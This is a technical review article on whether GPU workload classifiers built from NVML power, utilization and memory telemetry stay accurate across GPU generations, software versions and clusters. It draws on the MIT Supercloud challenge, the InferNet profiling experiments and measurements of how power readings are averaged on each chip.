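# Do GPU Workload Classifiers Transfer Across Hardware Generations and Clusters?

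## What is a GPU workload classifier, and what does transfer mean?

A GPU workload classifier is a program that infers what kind of job a graphics processing unit (GPU) is running from measurements of the chip, without access to the job's code or data. These measurements, called telemetry, include power draw, utilization, memory use and temperature, recorded over time. The classifier's label may be broad ("this chip is training a neural network") or narrow ("this chip is training a ResNet"). To build a classifier, researchers run known jobs, record the telemetry, and fit a statistical model that maps telemetry to job type. These examples come from specific chips in a specific computer cluster, running specific software. Transfer means that the labels stay correct when the chips, cluster or software change.

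### From readings to a label

On NVIDIA hardware, the readings usually come through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the programming interface that the command-line tool nvidia-smi is built on. NVIDIA lists utilization, temperature, power draw, power limits and clock rates among the states that NVML reports. The power figure covers the GPU and associated circuitry such as its memory, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_power_usage*. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines utilization as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel, meaning a program on the GPU, was executing. Utilization can therefore read 100% even if the kernel running throughout the period uses only a small part of the chip. Memory utilization is the percentage of time spent reading or writing memory, not the number of gigabytes in use.

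The pipeline in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) follows the usual steps. It polls nine NVML readings once a second: GPU and memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the PCIe link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. It then cuts each recording into short windows, which the classifier labels one at a time. A 30-second window holds 270 numbers, 30 for each reading.

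Software turns those numbers into 166 features. For each reading, it computes 13 summary statistics, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation, which gives 117 features. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a series resembles itself some seconds earlier. The rest include the slope of memory use, the fraction of time spent idle, and a measure of periodicity in the power draw. Some of the 166 features are level features, which depend on absolute size (mean watts, peak gigabytes), and others are shape features, which describe rhythm and pattern regardless of size.

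The features go to a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether mean power exceeds 250 watts, with a label at the end of each branch. Each tree is built from a random sample of the examples, with a random subset of the features available at each question.

Rahman and Tajdari used a forest of 400 trees and reached 98.2% accuracy on their whole collection of runs (a run is one execution of a job). Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, reached 89.8%, so interactions between features account for much of the forest's advantage. The forest outputs a probability, which a threshold turns into a label. The version meant for deployment uses two forests. One separates AI work from everything else using all the features. The other separates training from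 inference without the level features, because absolute watts and gigabytes tie a classifier to the GPUs it was trained on.

### Two different tasks

Researchers use GPU telemetry for two classification tasks. The first is to identify the neural network a job is running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets this task for training jobs on one cluster of NVIDIA V100 GPUs, with seven sensor readings as input and 26 network architectures as possible answers. The second is to distinguish training from inference (the use of a finished model) and from non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari's dataset for this task has 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, including video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and physical simulation.

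Accuracies on the two tasks are not directly comparable, because random guessing is right about 4% of the time with 26 equally common classes and half the time with two. A 26-class classifier is also always wrong about a new kind of network, since it must assign it to one of the existing classes, but a training detector can still be right if training the new network looks like training in general.

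### Why training has a rhythm

Transfer is physically plausible because training repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. For each small batch of examples, the network computes predictions in the forward pass. In the backward pass it computes gradients, which give the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights. When many GPUs share a job, they must also combine their gradients before the update, an exchange called an all-reduce.

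These phases draw different amounts of power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPUs in Microsoft's production systems can run close to their power limit during computation and fall close to idle during communication. The power limit is the maximum sustained power a GPU is designed or set to draw. For an H100, these levels are 700 watts and about 100 watts, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). *EasyRider* (2026) reports a drop of 80% within milliseconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) estimates that the compute-heavy phase typically takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

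Power also varies within each cycle. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power every 100 milliseconds while fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further. The forward pass appears as a short interval of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. There are also slower, deeper dips in power whenever the job pauses to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state.

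The sampling rate determines how much of this reaches a classifier. Choukse and colleagues saw power swings at rates from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Readings taken once a second can capture a cycle only if it lasts longer than two seconds. A shorter cycle appears as scatter between readings or as a false, slower cycle.

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt in a short burst of intense computation. During decode, it generates tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, which takes longer and draws less power because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Power draw can be periodic during inference as well as training. Wang and colleagues found that when a fixed number of requests was always in progress, requests tended to finish and be replaced together, so power draw repeated with a period close to the time one request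 takes. Periodic power draw therefore suggests that a workload is training but does not prove it.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source system is the hardware, software and jobs that supplied the labeled examples, and the target system is the hardware, software and jobs to which someone later applies the classifier. Transfer accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the target system when it has had no labeled data from that system. The GPUs that recur in the evidence are NVIDIA's data-center models: the V100 (Volta architecture, announced in 2017), the A100 (Ampere, 2020), the H100 (Hopper, 2022), the H200 (Hopper with more memory, 2023) and the B200 (Blackwell, 2024). The target system can differ from the source in GPU model, site, software version or group of users.

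Statisticians sort such changes by which probabilities they affect. Let *x* be the features of a window and *y* its true label. P(x) describes how often each pattern of readings occurs, P(y) is the mix of job types, and P(y given x) is the chance of each label given the readings. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of *x* and *y*, and separates three cases.

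In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y given x) stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that H100s and H200s run shorter and more regular fine-tuning iterations than earlier GPUs, at higher power and with steeper ramps. This is covariate shift if a fast, regular rhythm at 600 watts would also have meant training on the source system but never occurred there. The shift may be harmless, because a decision tree that splits at 250 watts sends a reading of 600 down the same branch as a reading of 290.

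**Label shift** means that P(y) changes while each type of job still produces the same readings. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of training windows and 95% of all others. In a research cluster where half the windows are training, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a cluster that mostly serves chatbots, where 100 of 2,000 windows are training, it raises 95 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so half its alarms are wrong even though its accuracy is still 95%.

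**Concept shift** is a change in P(y given x) itself. On a hypothetical older chip with a 400-watt limit, only training sustains 350 watts. On an H100, 350 watts is only half the limit, and token generation might well produce it, so the same reading could have a different correct label.

These categories fit GPU telemetry imperfectly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems where the features cause the label, but here the job causes the telemetry, much as a disease causes symptoms. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that the covariate shift assumption can still hold in such problems if the features leave no doubt about the label. That is plausible for a large training job at full load but doubtful for a small one that resembles inference.

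A new GPU generation can also change P(x) and P(y given x) together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this combination aside as rare and, at that time, impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common tasks. The textbook explains that no general remedy exists because, if every label flipped while the readings kept the same distribution, unlabeled data from the target would look exactly like data from the source. Unlabeled telemetry from a new cluster can therefore show that the distribution of readings has changed, but some labels are needed to tell whether there has also been a change in which workloads the readings indicate.

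Choosing different features can partly solve this problem. In the 350-watt example, dividing power by the chip's limit gives 0.88 on the older GPU and 0.5 on the H100, which removes the conflict. Whether a hardware change amounts to concept shift therefore depends partly on which features the designer gives the classifier.

### What a test holds out

Researchers measure accuracy on labeled data they set aside. The unit they set aside determines which of these shifts the test can expose.

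| Unit held out | What training and test data may still share | Question the accuracy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Window | The same run | Can the classifier fill in gaps in a recording it already has? |
| Run | The same workload on the same GPU model | Can it label a repeat of a known job? |
| Workload | The same GPU models and site | Can it label a new job on familiar hardware? |
| GPU model | The same workloads, software and laboratory | Can it label familiar jobs on an unfamiliar chip? |
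| Cluster | The broad job types, and perhaps the GPU model | Can it work at a site that supplied no labels? |

Holding out windows is the weakest test. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, a new 30-second window starts every 15 seconds, so neighboring windows share half their readings. If the windows were split at random, most of the test data would also be in the training data. They avoid this by keeping all the windows of a run on the same side of the split. Inria's tutorial page *Sample grouping* describes the same problem with handwritten digits. When one person's digits fall on both sides of the split, the model learns the handwriting instead of the digit.

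A similar problem can arise when one job produces several recordings. Tang and colleagues split more than 17,000 GPU recordings 80/20 into training and test sets, but these come from only 3,430 jobs, because a job that runs on several GPUs produces several recordings with the same label. Unless all of a job's recordings go into the same set, the classifier is tested partly on jobs it was trained on.

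In the general form of the stricter tests, a classifier is trained on every group but one and tested on the group left out, and this is repeated for each group. Scikit-learn implements this as *LeaveOneGroupOut*. When the groups are GPU models, this is a leave-one-GPU-out test.

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Cluster A provides data from five training runs and five inference runs, with 40 windows each. The training runs draw 240 to 290 watts. Four of the inference runs draw 120 to 170 watts. The fifth serves unusually large batches, draws 250 watts and occupies exactly 22.4 gigabytes of memory. A classifier trained on these data learns to label windows above 200 watts as training, unless memory use is 22.4 gigabytes, in which case it labels them as inference.

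- With windows held out, every test window has siblings in the training data. The exception for 22.4 gigabytes works, and accuracy is 100%.
- With runs held out one at a time, the odd inference run is missing from the training data just when the classifier needs it. The exception never forms, that run gets the label "training", and accuracy is 90%.
- With a cluster held out, the same rule goes to cluster B, which has newer chips. Its five training runs draw 480 to 620 watts and its five inference runs 230 to 330 watts, none of them at 22.4 gigabytes. Every run is above 200 watts, every run gets the label "training", and accuracy is 50%.

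If nine of cluster B's ten runs had been inference, the figure would have been 10%. Cluster B's telemetry contained enough information to separate its jobs perfectly with a cutoff near 400 watts, but the classifier used the wrong cutoff.

### Who needs transfer

Cluster operators want to know what their machines are running so that they can match jobs to hardware, schedule them well and find waste. Tang and colleagues give this as the purpose of their challenge. When an operator buys new GPUs, its existing labeled telemetry comes from the old ones, but it can run known jobs on the new machines to collect new labeled data.

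Someone verifying rules on AI development across many sites cannot stage labeled runs at each one, and would have to use one classifier developed on a few well-studied systems at all the rest. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe agreements under which an outside party must establish when a monitored cluster is training a model. They note that the rhythm of training varies from run to run with model size, batch size, the network between the chips, and the hardware. Some rules have already depended on knowing about training runs. For example, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a register of chips and their locations does not establish what the chips are doing.

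The two users also weigh errors differently. A regulator looking for undeclared training would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a cloud provider would raise the threshold to avoid flagging ordinary customers. Either choice works as intended only if an output of 0.8 means the same thing on the target system as on the source, and label shift alone is enough to make that false.

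## Do classifiers that name the neural network work on a different GPU?

The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge is the best-known public benchmark for identifying which neural network a GPU is running. Its recordings come from TX-Gaia, a research cluster at MIT. The cluster's GPU section has 224 servers with two V100s each (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021, *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*), and each V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory. The scheduler started nvidia-smi with every job and took readings from each of the job's GPUs ten times a second.

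The labeled part of the data covers 3,430 training jobs, which the MIT team ran and labeled by hand. The jobs fall into ten families of network and 26 classes. Twenty of the classes are image networks: three versions of VGG, six of ResNet, two of Inception and nine of U-Net. The others are two language models (BERT and DistilBERT) and four graph networks, which handle data such as molecules. U-Nets account for 1,431 jobs (42%), while each graph network has between 27 and 39.

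Each example in the challenge is about a minute of telemetry from one GPU, with 540 samples from each of seven sensors. The sensors measure GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, chip temperature, memory temperature and power draw. Tang and colleagues released seven versions of the dataset. One uses the first minute of each recording, one the middle minute, and five a random minute.

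### From 3,780 numbers to 28

Each window contains 540 samples from each of seven sensors, or 3,780 numbers. The most successful method in the challenge paper reduces them to 28. It first standardizes the readings by subtracting the dataset's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts watts, degrees and megabytes on a common scale. It then computes how much each sensor varies over the window (seven variances) and how strongly each pair of sensors rises and falls together (21 covariances).

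A window is a matrix *M* with 540 rows and seven columns, and the 28 features are the upper triangle of *M*ᵀ*M*. The entry for sensors *i* and *j* is the sum, over all 540 samples, of reading *i* times reading *j*. This sum is proportional to the covariance only if each sensor averages zero within the window. Standardizing does not ensure that, because it subtracts the average of the whole dataset, not the window's. If the code follows the printed formula, the features therefore depend on the sensors' average readings in the window as well as on how those readings vary.

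Suppose the V100 windows average 150 watts with a standard deviation of 50. A window at a steady 250 watts becomes a column of 2s, and its power entry is 540 × 2² = 2,160, although its power never varied. If the same job ran at a steady 450 watts on a larger chip, the entry would be 540 × 6² = 19,440, far outside the range of the training data.

### Accuracy on the V100 cluster

With these 28 features, a random forest reached 93.02% on the middle windows, the highest accuracy in the challenge paper. It scored between 90.0% and 90.9% on the five random sets and 81.80% on the first minute, where no method exceeded 83.17%. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs spend much of the first minute loading and preparing data, which looks similar whichever network the job uses.

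The choice of classifier already made a large difference on the V100s. On the same 28 features from the middle windows, a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes, reached 73.21%. An LSTM, a neural network that reads the samples in order, reached 92.09% without covariance features. Some larger networks did much worse, with the lowest at 65.67%.

Tang and colleagues also trained XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, and ranked the features by usefulness. The variances of GPU utilization and power draw were both in the top three. Both depend on how much a job's activity fluctuates, which is encouraging for transfer. But the variance of power draw also depends on the chip's power limit. When a job swings between idle and full load, its power draw varies over a wider range on a chip with a higher limit.

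In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy to at least 95% by dividing the recording of each whole job into 100 or 1,000 segments and using the mean or standard deviation of each segment. Their best accuracy from a single continuous stretch of samples was 90%. However, the method requires the complete recording, so it can identify a network only after the job has ended.

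### What the test data share with the training data

All these accuracies come from training and test data recorded on the same cluster, TX-Gaia. Both sets share the V100's power limit and memory size, the cluster's cooling and file system, and the MIT team's scripts. The free-memory reading also depends on the card. For example, a job that uses 20 gigabytes leaves 12 free on these V100s and 60 on an 80-gigabyte A100. A score of 93% is therefore evidence of accuracy on further recordings from TX-Gaia, but not of accuracy on other hardware.

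The test is also easier than it looks, because the 80/20 split was almost certainly made by recording, not by job. Neither paper mentions keeping a job's recordings together. Weiss and colleagues used scikit-learn's StratifiedShuffleSplit, which balances the classes but ignores which job a recording came from. Tang and colleagues do not name their method, but the sizes of their test sets also suggest a split by recording. In all seven datasets, the test set is exactly 20% of the recordings, rounded up. For example, 20% of the first-minute dataset's 18,238 recordings is 3,647.6, and its test set has 3,648. A split by job would rarely produce exactly that size, because jobs contribute different numbers of recordings.

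The counts also give a minimum for the overlap. Each dataset has at least 17,700 recordings from at most 3,430 jobs, so at least four in five recordings must come from jobs that produced two or more. Under a random 80/20 split, if a test recording's job produced one other recording, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training set. The chance of a match rises if the job produced more. At least 64% of test recordings should therefore share a job with a training recording. The true figure is probably much higher, since the average job produced about five recordings.

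GPUs that share a training job usually do the same work at the same time, so their recordings can be nearly identical. The middle minutes of recordings from the same job also cover roughly the same part of that job, which may partly explain why classifiers do better on middle minutes than on random ones. We don't know how much this overlap inflates the 93%. Splitting the recordings by job would measure the effect, and the raw data make this possible because MIT's accompanying notes describe a file that links each job ID to its network.

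Each label in this benchmark also stands for a dataset, a script and a framework (the software used to build the network), as well as the network itself. According to MIT, the VGG, ResNet and Inception jobs all used one set of TensorFlow benchmark scripts and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BERT, DistilBERT and the graph networks ran in PyTorch, a different framework, on other data. A classifier could therefore tell BERT from ResNet by the framework alone, and it might then fail on a ResNet written in PyTorch, even on the same V100.

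### The missing test on newer GPUs

No one appears to have published a test of a classifier trained on the V100 recordings and applied to an A100 or H100 running the same 26 networks. Rahman and Tajdari tested across GPU models from Ampere to Blackwell, but they did not include the V100, and their classifier detects training without naming the network.

*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) includes a small, related experiment in which a model uses telemetry to predict a score for how flexible a job's power use is. The model was fitted on H200 runs and explained 56% of the variance in the score on 34 H100 runs. The score itself changed little between the chips. Across six groups of matched runs, the rank correlation was 0.943, which is the value when two neighboring groups swap places. These results are modest evidence that telemetry keeps some of its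 meaning across chips. But both chips use the Hopper architecture, the model doesn't predict a network's name, and the paper describes the sample as too small to generalize from.

### A test between two Turing GPUs

The closest published experiment on naming networks uses different GPUs and richer data. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one NVIDIA GPU and tested them on another. They wanted to show that someone with access to a profiler could identify a model running on the same machine, which is a security risk. The GPUs were a data-center T4 in Google's Colab service and a workstation Quadro RTX 8000 in a local server. Both belong to Turing, the generation between Volta and Ampere.

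Developers use profilers such as NVIDIA's nvprof to find out where a program spends its time. For each kernel, nvprof lists the name, the number of calls, and the total, average, shortest and longest running times. Ten inferences with the image network GoogLeNet on the T4 called one convolution kernel 190 times, which took 32% of the profiled time. Ten inferences with the language model RoBERTa relied instead on matrix multiplication and called one such kernel 720 times. NVML reports how busy the chip is but doesn't name the kernels.

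InferNet also differs from the MIT challenge in that its workloads run inference on single inputs instead of training networks. Its pool of 90 architectures counts 24 networks twice, once in PyTorch and once in TensorFlow. Anwar and colleagues collected 20 profiles of each network on each GPU. In the basic test, a random forest trained on three-quarters of the profiles from 60 PyTorch networks named the network correctly in every remaining profile. It also scored 100% on a mixture of PyTorch and TensorFlow profiles.

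That result is less impressive than it sounds because the test profiles were repeats of jobs already in the training set. Anwar and colleagues note that repeated runs often give identical profiles. For most of their classifiers, one training profile per network worked as well as 20.

The profiles also include clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed, which NVML can report too. With these readings alone, the random forest reached 61.3% on the same GPU, and the next-best method reached 58.7%. These figures are only loosely comparable with the MIT results, because InferNet keeps a few summary values from ten short inferences, whereas each MIT window holds a minute of training. Still, almost all of InferNet's advantage comes from data that an NVML-based classifier would not have.

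Anwar and colleagues tested transfer across GPUs using 56 image networks and 25 kernel features. They trained on profiles of networks built to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, then tested on profiles of versions adapted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. A control test also switched from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 networks but kept the same GPU, so comparing the two tests separates the effect of the new system from the effect of the adapted networks.

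| Classifier | Same GPU, exact network | Quadro to T4, exact network | Quadro to T4, family | T4 to Quadro, exact network | T4 to Quadro, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 71.4% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 42.5% | 81.4% | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| Nearest centroid | 100% | 35.6% | 76.3% | 28.3% | 50.5% |
| K nearest neighbors | 100% | 35.2% | 74.1% | 28.1% | 51.2% |
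| Logistic regression | 100% | 34.1% | 78.5% | 28.5% | 48.1% |
| Neural network | 95.2% | 10.7% | 32.5% | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| AdaBoost | 35.4% | 6.2% | 26.1% | 34.1% | 65.2% |

Adapting the networks to CIFAR-10 did not lower the accuracy of the five best classifiers, but moving to the other GPU lowered it by at least 25 percentage points for each of them. Even the weakest classifier still did better than random guessing, which would be right 1.8% of the time with 56 networks.

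The two GPUs were in different computers with different software environments, so the drop may not be due to the chip alone. Anwar and colleagues appear to have selected the 25 features using labeled T4 profiles, which makes T4 to Quadro the stricter of the two tests. Small differences in the table mean little. For naive Bayes and k nearest neighbors, the paper gives a slightly lower score for having the right network among the top five guesses than for having it as the first guess, which is impossible for a single set of predictions.

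### Why the choice of classifier matters

Five classifiers all scored 100% on the GPU they were trained on, but their accuracy at naming the exact network on the other GPU ranged from 28% to 75%. This can happen because many rules can fit the source data perfectly, and which one a classifier learns depends on how it is built. Suppose that on the source GPU, network A calls a kernel 190 times and spends 9 milliseconds in it, while network B calls it 240 times and spends 12 milliseconds. "Over 10.5 milliseconds means B" and "over 215 calls means B" are then both perfect rules. On a GPU that runs the kernel in two-thirds of the time, A takes 6 milliseconds and B takes 8, so the rule based on time labels both networks A, while the rule based on calls still works.

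A random forest's fixed cutoffs work well across GPUs when the classes lie far apart. Cutoffs that separate 56 networks have to be close together, so a modest change in running times pushes readings across them. Nearest centroid and k nearest neighbors compare a profile with stored examples, so a general speed-up can bring it closer to the examples of a smaller network. Logistic regression and neural networks combine all the features using weights tuned together on the source GPU, and those weights no longer fit the data if only half the features shift.

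For each network, naive Bayes estimates how probable each reading is, treats the features as independent, and multiplies the probabilities. Anwar and colleagues do not explain why it outperforms the other classifiers. It may do so because a feature unaffected by the change of GPU, such as a count of calls, still raises the right network's score as much as before, while a shifted running time lowers every network's score.

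However, naive Bayes is not a safe choice in general. When Anwar and colleagues used all 450 kernel features unrelated to memory instead of the best 25, its accuracy in the same-GPU control fell from 100% to 63.5%. Logistic regression fell to 58.7%, and the random forest stayed at 100%. Which method was most robust thus depended on both the features and the kind of change. The random forest's first place in the MIT challenge gives little reason to expect it to be the best on an A100.

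### Why the family survives better than the variant

Naive Bayes named the exact network about 73% of the time on the other GPU and the right family, such as ResNet or VGG, more than 96% of the time. Part of this gap exists because families are easier to guess. The 56 networks belong to only 13 families, and 11 of the networks are EfficientNets, so a classifier that always answered "EfficientNet" would get the family right 20% of the time. Naive Bayes did far better than that, but the neural network classifier named the right family only 31% to 33% of the time.

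The rest of the gap has to do with how networks differ. Families tend to use different kinds of operation, which determine which kernels run. Language models rely on large matrix multiplications, for instance, while most image networks rely on convolutions. Variants within a family often use the same operations in different amounts. ResNet-101 is essentially a deeper ResNet-50, so it calls many of the same kernels more often. A new GPU changes how long each kernel takes, which obscures differences in amount more than differences in the kind of operation. Anwar and colleagues found that the two GPUs used largely the same kernels for a given network, and they attribute the transfer that did occur to this overlap.

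GoogLeNet and Inception v3 are one exception to the rule. They belong to the same family, but their profiles on the T4 look quite different. Inception v3 spends 39% of its time in a kernel that performs convolutions by Fourier transform, while GoogLeNet relies on another method. NVIDIA's software library chooses between such methods based on details like filter size.

If the same pattern held for NVML telemetry, a classifier trained on a V100 and moved to an A100 would confuse the nine U-Nets with one another before it confused a U-Net with BERT. This is only a guess, because in InferNet the kernel names reveal the family, whereas an NVML-based classifier would have to infer it from power, memory and utilization, all of which can change with the chip.

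Kernel names may not stay the same across a larger jump between generations either. The two most useful features in InferNet both concern a kernel called volta_sgemm_128x64_tn, whose name includes a GPU architecture, Volta. If NVIDIA's libraries use a different kernel for the same matrix multiplication on an H100, both features would be empty. Nsight Systems has also replaced nvprof as the profiler from version 11.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing. Testing InferNet on recent chips would therefore require a new way of collecting the profiles as well as new labels.

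### Changing the framework

Anwar and colleagues also tested transfer between PyTorch and TensorFlow, using 24 image networks that exist in both. Naive Bayes was again the most accurate at naming the exact network, with 58.2% when trained on PyTorch and tested on TensorFlow, and 64.1% in the other direction. The random forest reached 51.6% and 41.1%, logistic regression 26.1% and 20.8%, and the neural network 9.3% and 11.2%. Random guessing would give about 4%. Most classifiers were less accurate here than when the GPU changed, because the two frameworks use largely different kernels for the same network.

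The family was again easier to recognize. When trained on PyTorch profiles and tested on TensorFlow profiles, the random forest identified the right family 91.0% of the time, compared with 80.0% for naive Bayes. When trained on TensorFlow and tested on PyTorch, the random forest was right 66.9% of the time and naive Bayes 78.3%.

Training on profiles from both frameworks together almost eliminated the problem. The random forest and naive Bayes rose to 100%, k nearest neighbors to 96.5%, logistic regression to 93.1% and the neural network classifier to 84.4%. One classifier can therefore learn two quite different profiles for the same network, although this is no longer strictly transfer.

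The extra data are also quick to collect when the networks are known and available, since one profile takes 45 to 120 seconds. Anwar and colleagues did not report the equivalent experiment for hardware. With only two GPUs, they could not train on several GPU models and test on an unseen one.

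## Does a power or utilization reading mean the same thing on every GPU generation?

A power reading can mean different things on different GPU generations, unlike a count of kernel calls, one of InferNet's features, which means the same thing on any GPU. The V100's reading averages power over 10 milliseconds, while the H100's default reading averages it over one second, so a job could draw the same power on both and still leave different telemetry. Utilization, temperature and memory readings also differ between generations in their definitions or availability. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy on a new GPU even if the job behaves as before.

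### From a resistor to a reading

NVIDIA's GPUs measure their own power with shunt resistors, which have a very small, known resistance and sit in the path of the incoming current. A monitoring chip measures the small voltage drop that the current produces across the resistor. On the GeForce RTX 2060 Super, for example, the resistors are 5 milliohms, so 20 amps produce a drop of 0.1 volts. Multiplying 20 amps by the supply's 12 volts gives 240 watts. The driver averages these measurements over a period of time and reports the result through NVML.

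NVIDIA does not publish the details of this averaging. Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-Time Power Measurements*, 2023) worked them out by experiment on more than 70 GPUs, from the Fermi generation to Hopper. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between heavy arithmetic and sleep at precise intervals, so that its power draw follows a square wave. For the cards they could physically reach, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second.

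They first measured how often the reading changes by querying nvidia-smi rapidly and timing how long each value stayed the same, which was usually 20 milliseconds on a V100 and 101 on an A100. They then set the square wave's period to match this update period. If each reading averaged the whole interval since the last one, it would always cover one full cycle, and the readings would stay flat, halfway between high and low. The readings did stay flat on an RTX 3090. On an A100 they swung up and down, so each reading must have covered only part of the interval.

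To find out how much of each update period the reading averages over, the researchers ran the square wave at periods slightly shorter or longer than the update period, such as four-fifths or five-quarters of it. They calculated what nvidia-smi would have reported for a range of averaging windows and kept the window that best reproduced the shape of the real readings. Over repeated runs, the estimates for the A100 clustered around 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 3 milliseconds. Using the program's own square wave as the reference gave nearly the same estimate as using the external meter's readings, so the method also worked without a meter on GPUs in remote clusters.

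| GPU and power field | Time between new readings | Time each reading averages |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing GPUs | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere GPUs, default field, driver 530 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Other Ampere GPUs, default field, earlier and later drivers | 100 ms | 1 s |
| H100, instant field | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default field | 100 ms | 1 s |

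The meaning of a power reading depends on the driver version as well as the chip. On Ampere GPUs other than the A100, and on the Ada Lovelace generation, the default power field reported a one-second average until March 2023, when driver 530 shortened the window to 100 milliseconds. Later drivers went back to one second and moved the shorter average to a new "instant" field. A cluster that installed these updates as they came out would have recorded both one-second and 100-millisecond averages under the same field name.

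NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) broadly agrees with these findings. It describes the standard power function as a one-second average on Ampere and newer GPUs, except those built on the A100's GA100 chip. For GA100 and older chips, it calls the reading "instantaneous", but the experiments show it is an average over 25 milliseconds on the A100 and 10 milliseconds on the V100.

### An error that belongs to the card

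Yang and colleagues also compared steady readings with the external meter. On an RTX 3090, the two followed an almost perfect straight line from idle to full load, but the slope was not exactly 1, so the error was proportional to the power draw. NVIDIA's documentation at the time specified accuracy within 5 watts. The error was within 5% in most cases, or up to 35 watts at a draw of 700 watts. Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to manufacturing tolerances in the resistors and saw no pattern by model or manufacturer.

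Two cards of the same model that both draw 400 watts might report 380 and 420. This error shifts features based on power level, such as mean power, but the shift is small compared with the difference in power limits between generations. The percentage error is nearly constant on any one card, so it doesn't change the timing of the rises and falls in a recording. It is mainly a problem for a classifier trained on only a few cards, which could learn one card's error as a property of the jobs that ran on it.

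### What averaging does to a rhythm

Averaging has a much larger effect on rhythm. A window much shorter than one cycle catches the power at a particular height. A window that covers several cycles takes in highs and lows together, and they mostly cancel. If power rises and falls smoothly *f* times a second, averaging over *T* seconds multiplies the size of the swing by

|sin(π*fT*) / (π*fT*)|

Suppose a training job swings between 300 and 400 watts 2.5 times a second.

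- On a V100, *T* is 0.01 seconds and π*fT* is 0.079. The multiplier is 0.999, so the 100-watt swing reads as about 100 watts.
- On an A100, *T* is 0.025 and π*fT* is 0.196. The multiplier is 0.994, and the swing reads as 99 watts.
- In the H100's default field, *T* is 1 and π*fT* is 7.85. The multiplier is 0.127, and the swing reads as 13 watts.

The mean reading is 350 watts on all three chips. On an RTX 3090, the same swing would appear as 13 watts with an early driver, 90 watts with driver 530, and 13 watts again after the next driver update.

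The loss depends on how long a cycle takes. For a true swing of 100 watts, the formula gives:

| Time per cycle | V100 | A100 | H100, default field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 W | 100 W | 98 W |
| 2 s | 100 W | 100 W | 64 W |
| 1 s | 100 W | 100 W | 0 W |
| 0.4 s | 100 W | 99 W | 13 W |

Cycles of exactly one second, half a second or a third of a second disappear from the H100's default readings because each one-second window contains a whole number of them. Real power traces have sharper edges than this smooth wave, which changes the numbers somewhat. For example, a square wave with a 0.4-second period would keep a swing of 20 watts. Slow cycles, such as those of large jobs with ten-second steps, appear almost unchanged in the readings from every chip.

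Averaging shrinks the variance of the power readings more than the swing, because variance depends on the square of the swing. In the 2.5-hertz example, the standard deviation falls from 35 watts on the V100 to 4.5 on the H100, and the variance falls by about 98%. The variance of power draw was one of the three most useful features in the MIT challenge, so a classifier trained on those V100 recordings could misclassify an H100 training job with large power swings as one with nearly steady power. Polling once a second doesn't avoid the problem, because averaging on the H100 removes most of a fast swing before the poll, while on a V100 the swing would still show up as scatter between readings.

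Autocorrelation changes in a different way. At the MIT recordings' rate of ten readings a second, neighboring readings from the H100's default field share nine-tenths of their one-second windows. Even if the power varied at random, the correlation between consecutive readings would be about 0.9. On a V100 the windows don't overlap, so a high correlation there gives information about the job.

Averaging over a one-second window also delays the power reading by half a second on average. In a job with a two-second cycle, that is a quarter of a cycle, enough to reduce the correlation between power and a promptly reported utilization reading from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Most of the 28 features in the challenge's best method are correlations of this kind.

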